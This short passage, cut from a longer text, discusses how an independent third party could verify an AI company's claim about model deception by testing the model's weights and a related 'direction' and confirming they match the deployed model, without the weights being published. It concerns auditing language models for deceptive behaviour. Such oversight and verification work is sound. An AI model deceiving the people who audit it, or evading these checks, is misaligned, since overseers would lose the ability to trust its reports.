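The public would have to trust the third party, but would no longer depend on the company's account alone. The third party would also need to confirm that the weights it tested belong to the model customers use. For the deception claim, the company could allow all of this without publishing the weights or the direction.
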